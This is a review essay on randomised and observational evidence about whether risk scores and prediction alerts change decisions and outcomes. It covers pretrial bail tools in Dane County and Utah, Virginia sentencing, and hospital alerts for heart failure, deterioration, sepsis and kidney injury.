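Much of the hope for risk scores in court came from a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). They trained a machine learning model on bail cases from New York City, then calculated what would have happened if its risk ranking had decided who went to jail. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailing would have fallen by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mostly means missing court.

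The gains were large because the judges ranked defendants badly. They often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge, and treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. The extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk, when they should have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were useful information.

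These figures describe the score alone, because no judge saw the predictions and the simulation replaced the judge's decision with a fixed rule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a reanalysis of the same data by Rambachan (2024), which assumes less about what judges are trying to achieve. It found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk, and that a model would do better in the cases where they made those mistakes. Whether a model should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

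Courts that adopted risk scores, usually simple points tables, gave them to judges as advice. Two randomised trials of the PSA show what happened when judges received its scores.

### Dane County's trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County gave the PSA to the judge in a random half of bail hearings. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer received it too, according to the final report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The PSA could therefore also affect a decision through the lawyers' arguments.

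The most detailed analysis, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, covers 1,891 first arrests, or around 40% of the enrolled cases. It compares the judge's decisions with the recommendation, which a computer produced for every case whether or not the judge saw it:

| | Judge didn't see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: signature bond. Judge: signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
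| Recommendation: signature bond. Judge: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Recommendation: cash bail. Judge: signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Recommendation: cash bail. Judge: cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Adding the first and last rows gives the rate of agreement, which was 69.9% without the PSA and 75.5% with it. Showing the PSA therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is the figure for cases in which the judge didn't see it. Even 75% overstates the tool's influence, because most of that agreement would have happened anyway.

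The PSA hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail (25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it). It mostly changed who got bail. For example, Danser and colleagues report that among defendants at level 5 for new arrest, the judge gave 58% a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it. The share given bail of $500 or less rose by nearly as much.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. Counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues presented in 2024 show roughly what this means for new arrests:

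| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |

Since correct releases rose by 0.7 points, unnecessary bail must have fallen by the same amount, apart from random variation. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points. The same calculation shows errors rising by about 1 point for missed hearings and 2 points for violent arrests. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. For new arrests, the 95% margin of error runs from about 9 points fewer errors to about 6 points more. The published analysis uses slightly updated outcomes and adjusts for the defendants' records, which should narrow that range somewhat.

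Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial "reasonably powered" and infer that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. But the trial could have missed a gain of a few points, which would be worthwhile for a tool that costs little to run.

In the final report, new arrests followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness also showed no significant difference. Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA did no harm but brought none of the improvements the county had hoped for. Before these results were available, the county announced in a memo to the courts (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*) that from January 2020 staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

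### The county's rule and a language model without a judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the judge had always followed the county's rule. The rule recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Following the rule would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail, and would not clearly have prevented more of the releases that ended in an arrest or a missed hearing.

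Whether the judge did better overall than the rule depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a release that goes wrong. For new arrests, the data clearly favour the judge only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. The threshold is 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent arrests. The data do not clearly favour the rule at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

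Someone who accepts a ratio of 1.78 should set bail only for defendants whose baseline risk is above 1.78 ÷ 2.78, or 64%. Only about a quarter of defendants had a new arrest, so few can have been above that level. By this standard, almost any rule that set bail less often than the PSA-based rule would have looked better, however well or badly it ranked defendants by risk, and the judge did set bail less often. The comparison therefore tests Dane County's cut-offs as much as the PSA's predictions.

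The researchers also studied when the judge should see the PSA. The best simple policy was to show it only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed hearings and new arrests. Even this would have lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it.

The researchers then gave the same task to Llama 3, an open language model Meta released in 2024. In the prompt, they listed the facts the PSA uses and told the model to weigh the risk of unnecessary jail against the three risks of misconduct. Llama 3 was harsher than the judge in every group of defendants. It would have imposed more unnecessary bail and made more errors in total.

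Language models have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to how a current one would do. The result also depends on the prompt, which didn't state how common new arrests are in Dane County or how to weigh one kind of error against another. Without knowing the base rate, a model could easily overestimate the danger of an ordinary criminal record. The test would be easy to repeat with a better model, because the trial data are public and Ben-Michael and colleagues printed the full prompt, but that model would still have only the few facts the PSA uses.

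### Utah's trial

The second trial took place in four Utah counties (Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan), where Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests. Defendants were randomly assigned to have their judge receive the PSA or not, and each defendant stayed in the same group for any later arrest.

Utah's judges made the first decision about bail from a file, without a hearing or arguments from a prosecutor or defence lawyer. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any record they found if they searched for the defendant online. They had less private information than judges who meet the defendant, so one might expect a score to affect their decisions more.

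| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

"Release" here means release without cash bail, and the last row follows by subtraction. The 52.7% is a share of all the cases without the PSA, not of the release recommendations. The 13.3% in the row above is 671 cases, so the percentages must be out of about 5,000, the size of the whole group. Release was the recommendation in 66.0% of those cases (13.3 + 52.7), and judges set bail in about 80% of them. Judges who saw the PSA set bail in about 72% of the cases where release was recommended.

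Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas Dane County's judge was more lenient than it. Seeing the PSA still had a similar effect in both places on how often judges agreed with it. In Utah, agreement rose 6 points, from 42.3% to 48.3%. In Dane County, the changes towards bail and towards release cancelled out, but in Utah most changes were towards release, and the share of defendants released without bail rose from 18.3% to 23.6%.

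The extra releases may have led to a few more arrests. Combining the arrest rates that Imai and colleagues report for the four rows gives a two-year rate of new arrests of about 16.3% for defendants without the PSA and 17.1% for those with it. The 0.8-point difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on the cost of cash bail. Let a new arrest cost 1 and cash bail cost c. For every 100 defendants, the PSA avoided about 5.3 bail decisions and may have added 0.8 arrests. It was worthwhile if

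5.3 × c > 0.8

which means that c must be above about 0.15. Someone who thinks that setting bail is at least a sixth as bad as a new arrest should favour giving judges the PSA. Allowing for the margin of error on arrests, the break-even point could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4.

Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a fuller analysis that adjusts for everything in the files, including the officers' statements. The higher the penalty assigned to bail, the wider the range of other penalties for which the data favour decisions made with the PSA. Giving a little weight to regret about unnecessary bail also strengthens the case for using the PSA. Giving it more weight helps less, because in their set-up this also increases the penalty for releasing someone whom bail would have kept out of trouble. For some values, the data don't clearly favour deciding with or without the PSA.

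This result is better than Dane County's for people who want less cash bail, but the improvement may have little to do with prediction, because telling judges to release more people might have had the same effect. To show that the score helped, a trial would need to compare the PSA with another way of releasing an extra 5 people in every 100.

### What the judges actually saw

Neither trial tested a prediction-only score, because judges in both Utah and Dane County saw a recommendation alongside the scores. Utah's report also listed the events in the person's criminal history that counted toward the scores. A Utah judge who would otherwise have skipped the online search could have learned something from that list without looking at the scores.

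In Utah, judges who saw the PSA became more lenient when it recommended release and barely changed when it didn't. They might have learned from the low scores that these defendants were safer than they had thought. Or they might have felt that an official recommendation would protect them from blame if a release went wrong. The first explanation would also apply to a prediction-only score, but the second probably wouldn't, because such a score comes without a recommendation.

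The trials in Dane County and Utah do not show the effect of the scores alone. It could be smaller than the effect of the full report, or larger if judges who find a recommendation too harsh or too lenient dismiss the scores as well. Kentucky's 2011 reform offers more direct evidence on the recommendation, because judges there already had the scores. A trial could separate the effects of the criminal history, the scores, and the recommendation by giving some judges nothing, some only the history, some the history with scores, and some the full report.

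### Virginia's sentencing score

Judges in Virginia have had a risk score for sentencing since 2003, along with a recommendation to divert some low-risk people from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences became longer for defendants with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores, as the score's designers would have wanted. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over the years, a decline that a study lasting only a few months would have missed.

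Judges departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race predicted these departures. Judges seem to have been especially lenient with young people. In simulations by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), the largest effect of full compliance with the recommendations would have been an increase in the relative imprisonment of defendants under 23. Youth predicts reoffending, so it raises a defendant's risk score, which counts in favor of prison. Many judges presumably see youth as a reason for mercy, since a 19-year-old may be less to blame for a crime than a 40-year-old.

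In a simulation where Virginia's judges always followed the recommendations, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. That is roughly what the legislature wanted when it introduced the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this simulation as more tentative than the one by Kleinberg and colleagues. The Virginia simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges acted on information that the score leaves out.

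The Virginia evidence does not come from a randomised trial, and it concerns sentencing rather than bail. A sentence is partly a punishment, so a judge may have good reason to imprison a low-risk person who has committed a terrible crime. The Virginia results show that a score can change sentences, but they are a weaker test of whether it helps judges predict better.

### Before-and-after studies and reviews

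Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014 along with other changes to its bail policy. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county then released more defendants, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. These results are encouraging for the reforms as a whole, but they don't show what the PSA contributed. The county had already been using a different risk tool, so the study has no period without a risk score for comparison.

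Many studies of risk tools have this problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 systematic review by Viljoen and co-authors, which pooled 22 observational studies. After courts adopted a tool, the odds of imprisonment were 0.63 times the odds without it, and the odds of reoffending were 0.85 times. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but they would matter a lot if the tools had caused them. In a court that jails 40 of every 100 people, an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower the number to about 30, and a ratio of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%.

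The reviewers rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias and the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt a tool because they already want to jail fewer people, and they might have done so without it. The trials in Dane County and Utah avoid this problem, and neither found an effect on outcomes as favourable as the pooled estimates. The trials deserve more weight than the 22 studies together, although they tested one tool in two states, while the review covered many tools.

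### Racial differences

The evidence on race is thin and mixed. In a 2024 systematic review of 21 articles, Lawson and co-authors found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently. They also found few high-quality studies, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

In Dane County's 1,891 cases, the judge set cash bail for 27.3% of non-white defendants and 23.4% of white defendants without the PSA, and for 26.3% and 25.0% with it. The gap narrowed from 3.9 percentage points to 1.3, but a change of that size could easily be chance. The largest change in any group was among non-white women, for whom cash bail fell from 17 of 81 cases to 6 of 73. This isn't strong evidence of an effect either, because there were so few cases and a change could have appeared by chance in any of four groups.

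Replacing the judge with the county's rule would probably have been worse for non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the rule would have made significantly more errors than the judge about whether these defendants would be arrested again, mainly by imposing unnecessary bail. For white defendants, the comparison was inconclusive. In the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model could have reduced crime and jailing while also reducing racial disparities. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different tools, courts and cut-offs.

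In Virginia, Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same recommendation. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that following the score strictly might have slightly widened the racial gap in sentences. Both can be true if Black defendants had higher scores on average, because judges could then have added a bias of their own while also softening some of the score's effects, for example by showing leniency to young defendants.

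### Why the effects were small

The PSA may be too weak a predictor. Danser and colleagues found that Dane County defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. They consider this one of the two most likely reasons for the lack of any effect. But their comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail. The judge may have kept the riskiest high scorers in jail or put them under closer supervision, and either would make the score look less predictive than it is.

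The PSA did better in Utah. Among defendants whom judges released without seeing it, police rearrested 9.8% of those it had recommended for release and 17.4% of the others. Among those given cash bail, the figures were 14.0% and 23.1%. The PSA therefore contained information about the risk of rearrest that the judges' decisions didn't fully reflect. A weak score could plausibly explain the results in Dane County, but it is a less convincing explanation for those in Utah.

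Judges may instead have disregarded a useful score. In Dane County, the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and showing it to the judge reduced that disagreement by less than a fifth. In Utah, the reduction was only about a tenth. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Virginia and Kentucky, argue that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

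Ignoring a score's advice makes decisions worse only if the advice is good. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges would have done better by following the score's ranking. In Dane County, following the recommendation more often would have led to more unnecessary bail, so the judge's resistance probably did little harm. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

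Judges also have aims other than preventing misconduct, as their treatment of young defendants in Virginia suggests. This could explain why Utah's judges set bail in 80% of the cases where the tool recommended release. They decided alone, from the police's account, shortly after an arrest. A later hearing could change the decision, so some may have used bail to hold people until someone could review the case properly. A more accurate score wouldn't have changed the mind of a judge who was doing this.

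Finally, cash bail may not change behaviour much, which is the other explanation Danser and colleagues favour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people in Dane County would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way. At level 5 for new arrest, the PSA led to 13 more bail decisions per 100 defendants. If 5% of those 13 responded to bail, this would have prevented less than one new arrest per 100 defendants. Utah's figures are compatible with this. If 5% of the people whom judges released because of the PSA had been arrested as a result, arrests would have risen by about 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of the observed rise of 0.8 points.

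Bail's weak effect can explain why new arrests didn't fall in Dane County, but not why the judge's decisions weren't more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure of accuracy doesn't depend on whether bail works, so the judge's accuracy should have risen if the score was good and the judge followed it. At least part of the explanation must therefore be that the score was weak, that the judge made little use of it, or that the trial was too small to detect an improvement.

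The rule simulated by Kleinberg and colleagues chose between release and jail, so its results don't depend on whether bail is effective. In Dane County, the PSA didn't change the number of days people spent in jail and mostly moved defendants between a signature bond and a few hundred dollars of bail. Even a judge who followed a perfect score would have had trouble reducing crime by a quarter through such changes in bail.

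## What happened when clinicians were shown predicted risks

Both court trials gave judges a recommendation along with the scores. Medical researchers have tested predictions without recommendations, and two large trials had different results. In one, doctors who saw each patient's risk of death treated patients no differently. In the other, showing the predicted risk as a coloured icon on a screen appeared to prevent a third of deaths.

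### Doctors who saw the risk of death

The REVEAL-HF trial ran in the Yale New Haven Health System from November 2019 to March 2021. Researchers randomised 3,124 adults in hospital with heart failure, a condition in which the heart can't pump enough blood for the body's needs. Clinicians saw an alert while using the electronic records of 1,590 of these patients. According to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022), the alert gave the patient's estimated chance of dying within a year and a label from "very low" (under 5%) to "very high" (over 50%). Clinicians could mark the estimate as appropriate, too high or too low. The alert gave no advice, and the hospitals added no staff.

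In the alert group, 38.9% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days or died within a year, compared with 39.3% in the other group. The margin of error for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points fewer in the alert group to 3 points more. Doctors prescribed heart failure drugs, implanted defibrillators and referred patients to palliative care at similar rates in both groups. The score was a reasonable predictor, with an AUC of 0.74, slightly above the range for pretrial tools.

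Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, said in Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022) that without recommendations "clinicians do not know what to do with this information". That is plausible, but the trial can't test it because no group received recommendations. The doctors may have learned nothing new, since the estimate came from age, blood pressure, blood tests and similar facts in the record. Most estimates were also reassuring, with about three quarters of patients having an estimated risk below 15% and only about 6% above 30%. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a null result can also mean that a useful tool reached people in an unhelpful way.

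A doctor who took the estimate seriously would still have had to decide what to do about it. A 40% risk of dying within a year could be a reason to prescribe more drugs, or to stop aggressive treatment and call in palliative care. In a bail court, by contrast, a high score implies an obvious policy. In both groups of the trial, patients at higher risk tended to be less likely to receive heart failure drugs, perhaps because frail patients tolerate them badly.

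Another trial, PROMPT-HF, tested advice instead of a prediction. Its alert listed the drugs that guidelines recommended for each patient and appeared when the clinician opened the order screen, according to Healio's *EHR alerts boosted prescription of guideline-recommended heart failure therapies* (2022). Within 30 days, 25.7% of the 685 patients in the alert group had been prescribed an additional type of drug, compared with 18.7% of the 625 others (I.M. Matters, 2022). AstraZeneca, which sells heart failure drugs, paid for the trial and employed three of its authors.

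PROMPT-HF and REVEAL-HF differed in their patients as well as their alerts, so comparing them doesn't establish that advice works where prediction fails. Everyone in PROMPT-HF had a reduced ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. The evidence for the standard drugs is strongest in this group, which made up only 23% of the patients in REVEAL-HF. If an alert had raised prescribing by 7 points among those patients and had no effect on anyone else, the rate across the whole trial would have risen by 1.6 points.

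Prescribing is also much easier to change than survival. Suppose an alert leads 7 more patients in every 100 to take a drug that lowers their risk of dying within a year from 20% to 15%. That prevents 0.35 deaths per 100 patients, and a trial would need roughly 200,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. REVEAL-HF was far too small to rule out such a benefit, so its finding that doctors' treatment decisions didn't change is more informative.

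### A prognosis and a nurse

The best-known early trial of prognostic information is SUPPORT, reported in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors et al., 1995). The investigators first observed how American hospitals cared for such patients and found serious shortcomings. They then ran a trial with 4,804 patients. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chances of survival and disability, and a specially trained nurse talked with patients, families and doctors about the prognosis, pain control and the patient's wishes.

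Neither care nor outcomes improved. Hospitals used about 5% more resources on the intervention group, with a margin of error from 1% less to 12% more, so the trial nearly rules out any saving.

SUPPORT tested more than a prediction-only score, because the intervention included a trained nurse whose job was to get doctors and patients to discuss the prognosis. Its result is in one way more discouraging than REVEAL-HF's, since the hospitals had this extra help. But the intervention didn't tie a poor prognosis to any particular treatment. The investigators concluded that "more proactive and forceful measures may be needed". The trial is also three decades old, and doctors may now be more willing to discuss dying.

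### A coloured icon on the patient list

CONCERN is an early warning system for hospital patients. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and write more notes than the rules require. CONCERN's machine learning model uses these patterns to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours, and updates the prediction every hour. The patient's nurses, doctors and other prescribers see a green, yellow or red icon on their patient list and can double-click it for details.

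*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the icon in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The trial randomised 74 wards and intensive care units, half to show the icon and half to hide it, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. The hospitals kept their existing rules about when to call for help, so the icon was a prediction-only score, although a red mark beside a patient's name is close to advice that a nurse should check on the patient.

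In the units with the icon, 181 patients died (0.55%), compared with 265 (0.95%) in the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Rossetti and colleagues estimate that the icon lowered the risk of death by 36%, with a margin of error from 22% to 47%. Stays averaged 158 hours with the icon and 173 without it, a 9% reduction, not 11% as the paper states. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. Rossetti and colleagues think the additional transfers helped, because earlier intensive care can save patients who are getting worse.

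A 36% fall in deaths is a large effect for an icon, and the way the researchers counted deaths may have exaggerated it. They counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. Since transfers rose, some deaths may not have been counted. But this can't explain the whole fall. At the other units' rates, the units with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so deaths would have fallen even if every extra transfer had ended in death.

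A bigger worry is that the researchers excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more dying patients would have been excluded from the icon group, and its death rate would have fallen without anyone living longer. The researchers excluded 18,156 stays in all, so a small imbalance among them could account for many of the 133 deaths. A count of all deaths, including those of excluded patients, would show whether this happened.

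The units without the icon also included more intensive care units (12, compared with 9), where deaths are more common. The 36% estimate adjusts for this, but NEJM Journal Watch's figure of one death prevented for every 250 patients appears to come from the unadjusted rates.

If the effect is real, it may come from sharing information that only some of the staff had. A doctor who visits a ward once a day may not know that a nurse has been worried about a patient since midnight. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as crediting the system with "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". REVEAL-HF's estimate, by contrast, summarised test results that doctors could already see. CONCERN also predicted risk over the next day, while REVEAL-HF predicted it over the next year. The obvious first step after a red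 icon is to examine the patient, which takes little effort.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early, which makes sepsis a natural target for alerts. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the SCREEN trial, which took place in five Saudi hospitals. It is the largest trial described here that required clinicians to respond to alerts.

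The score gave one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours set off a "possible sepsis" alert. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the nurse then had to notify a doctor, who had to assess the patient and record whether the condition looked like sepsis. The doctor still chose the treatment. The hospitals also added training, a dashboard showing how each ward responded, and feedback every two weeks.

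The alert changed what clinicians did, though not by much. Critical Care Reviews gives figures for patients who met the alert's criteria on wards where staff could see it and on wards where it was hidden:

| Care of patients who met the criteria | Alert hidden | Alert visible |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor acknowledged the alert | 12.7% | 72.3% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 6.8% | 14.4% |
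| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 49.9% | 60.3% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 72.2% | 80.8% |

Some patients on the hidden-alert wards moved to wards with visible alerts, which is probably why doctors acknowledged some of their alerts. Even though the visible alert required a response, 86% of patients who had a visible alert didn't have a lactate test, a standard check for sepsis, within 12 hours.

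The alert appeared to save lives only after a statistical adjustment. Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients on wards with the alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (margin of error 7% to 23%).

The gap between the raw and adjusted results comes from the trial's stepped-wedge design, in which wards switched the alert on in random order, a few at a time, until all of them had it. Most patients without the alert therefore came early in the trial, while most with it came later, during the pandemic. COVID-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients on wards with the alert and 5.2% on wards without it. The later patients were probably sicker, so the results clearly needed some adjustment, but a different model of the pandemic's effect could have produced a different result.

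Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* criticises the trial for counting only deaths in hospital, so that a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. It also mistakenly uses the raw death rates to suggest that the alert prevented one death for every 1,000 patients, when the raw rate was slightly lower among patients without the alert.

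The adjusted results also include harms. The odds rose by 24% for an emergency cardiac arrest call, by 20% for new dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and by 30% for infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads after antibiotic use. These figures come from the same kind of adjustment as the fall in deaths, so it would be inconsistent to believe the benefit and dismiss the harms.

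Earlier trials had mixed results. The SCREEN protocol describes two trials in intensive care units, with 442 and 417 patients, in which electronic screening brought no benefit. In another trial, adding a machine learning algorithm to an existing sepsis alert shortened the average stay from 13.0 to 10.3 days and lowered mortality.

### When the score brings somebody to the patient

Some hospitals send the prediction to a person whose job is to respond to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live clinical use. The largest effort was the Advance Alert Monitor, which 19 American hospitals adopted at different times. Nurses working remotely reviewed hourly risk scores for patients on ordinary wards. Among patients whose scores set off an alert, the risk of death within 30 days was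 16% lower than in hospitals that hadn't yet adopted the system.

That result is encouraging for a large system, but the hospitals were not randomised, and the system added nurses as well as scores. Experienced nurses reviewing patients' records around the clock might save some lives even without a risk score.

A smaller study in the review did randomise patients. In one emergency department, a machine learning system flagged possible sepsis to staff and notified a pharmacist. Among 598 patients with sepsis, the typical time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The alert could plausibly have helped by speeding up antibiotics, but the pharmacist may have mattered more than the prediction.

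Researchers studying a third system, TREWS, compared patients by how clinicians responded to the alert. Patients whose doctors confirm an alert quickly may differ from the others in ways that affect survival, such as having more obvious sepsis or more attentive doctors. The comparison therefore can't show what would have happened without the alert.

Researchers at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis sent alerts about deteriorating patients directly to the rapid response team, the specialists who come to a ward in an emergency. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, 17.8% of patients moved to intensive care when the team received the alerts, compared with 18.2% when it didn't. The trial had only 571 patients, too few to reliably detect a difference of several percentage points.

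The clearest disappointment for the idea of linking predictions to actions came from the ALLEVIATE-HF trial in May 2026. Small implanted heart monitors raised an alert when a patient's heart failure seemed likely to get worse, and patients in the intervention group then received extra medication as needed. The American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026) reports 931 such interventions, only three of which led to a serious side effect from the medication.

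Patients did no better as a result. The researchers compared patients in the two groups on deaths and heart failure events, then on symptoms, and then on how far they could walk in six minutes. Patients in the intervention group won 79 comparisons for every 100 they lost. The groups' symptoms had differed at the start, and after adjusting for this, wins and losses were almost exactly equal. Deaths and heart failure events were 43% more frequent in the intervention group, although the College doesn't describe this difference as significant. There was evidence that the planned response to the prediction took place, so the most likely explanation is that the medication didn't help these patients at that point.

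### Kidney-injury alerts

An alert for acute kidney injury reports damage that has already begun, so it isn't a risk score. A computer compares a patient's blood tests over time and notifies clinicians if creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has risen sharply. These alerts are still useful evidence, because they give clinicians accurate, urgent information about an injury that no drug reverses. Clinicians can do little more than remove causes, such as harmful medicines, and support the patient.

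The first randomised trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, included 2,393 patients. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports that the alert didn't change how often doctors consulted kidney specialists or prescribed drugs that can harm the kidneys. The alert also didn't improve the combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. A later exploratory analysis tried to identify who would benefit from an alert. The best candidates seemed to be patients whose injury developed slowly, including older patients and women, possibly because doctors are more likely to miss a slow decline.

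Some trials found signs of harm. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* describes more dialysis with alerts among surgical patients in a 2015 trial, and more deaths with alerts in non-teaching hospitals in a 2021 trial. The 2021 trial's researchers think the extra deaths were a real effect and, according to the meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, suggested unnecessary intravenous fluids as one possible cause. Both findings come from subgroups, where chance differences are common. The meta-analysis pooled the studies and found more dialysis with alerts but no clear effect on deaths.

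Seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes for patients, while none of the three earlier randomised trials showed a clear benefit. The SCREEN protocol explains how the same gap could arise with sepsis. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 severe cases a year, of whom 20 die. After it introduces an alert, it also records 60 mild cases that staff used to miss, of whom 1 dies. Mortality among recorded cases falls from 20% to 13%, although the same people die. This could make almost any alert look more effective than it is in a before-and-after study.

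### Does a score help only when it comes with an action?

Ahmad's conclusion from REVEAL-HF, that risk scores need recommendations in order to matter, is common among people who design these tools. Setting the studies side by side gives it only partial support:

| Study | What appeared, and to whom | Required response or added staff | Was an effective treatment available? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
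| REVEAL-HF | One-year risk of death, to clinicians using the record | None | Best evidence in about a quarter of patients | No change in treatment or outcomes |
| CONCERN | Coloured icon for risk in the next 24 hours, to the whole care team | None | Often, depending on the cause | Fewer deaths, more intensive care transfers |
| SUPPORT | Chances of survival and disability, to doctors | Trained nurse | No particular treatment followed | No improvement |
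| PROMPT-HF | Recommended drugs, to clinicians placing orders | Recommendation only | Yes | More prescribing |
| SCREEN | Sepsis alert, to nurses and doctors | Required assessment, training, feedback | Yes | Fewer deaths after adjustment only, some harms |
| Emergency department sepsis flag | Sepsis flag, to staff and a pharmacist | Pharmacist notified | Yes | Faster antibiotics, more days out of hospital |
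| Advance Alert Monitor (not randomised) | Hourly risk scores, to remote nurses | Remote nurses | Often, depending on the cause | Fewer deaths |
| Barnes-Jewish | Deterioration alert, to the rapid response team | Alert went to an existing team | Often, depending on the cause | No change in intensive care transfers |
| ALLEVIATE-HF | Alert from an implanted monitor | Extra medication | Unproven at this stage of illness | No improvement |
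| First kidney-alert trial | Notice of existing injury, to clinicians | None | Mostly supportive care | No change in care or outcomes |

If the CONCERN result holds up, a score can help without any prescribed action. SUPPORT and ALLEVIATE-HF show that adding staff or a treatment doesn't guarantee a benefit. The table fits reasonably well with the more modest claim that a score works better with an action than without one. Taj and colleagues reach a similar view, that the benefit depends as much on how alerts reach people and what people do about them as on how well the model predicts. Their nine studies don't include CONCERN, which would have been the main evidence against that view.

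The table can't establish even the modest version of this claim, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Systems with a required response mostly deal with emergencies, where treatment can help within hours, while REVEAL-HF predicted death over a year. That difference, rather than the required response, might explain why SCREEN's sepsis alert did better than REVEAL-HF's mortality score. The studies also measured different outcomes, and PROMPT-HF would look much less impressive if its main outcome were survival. Several of the null results come from trials too small to detect a modest benefit.

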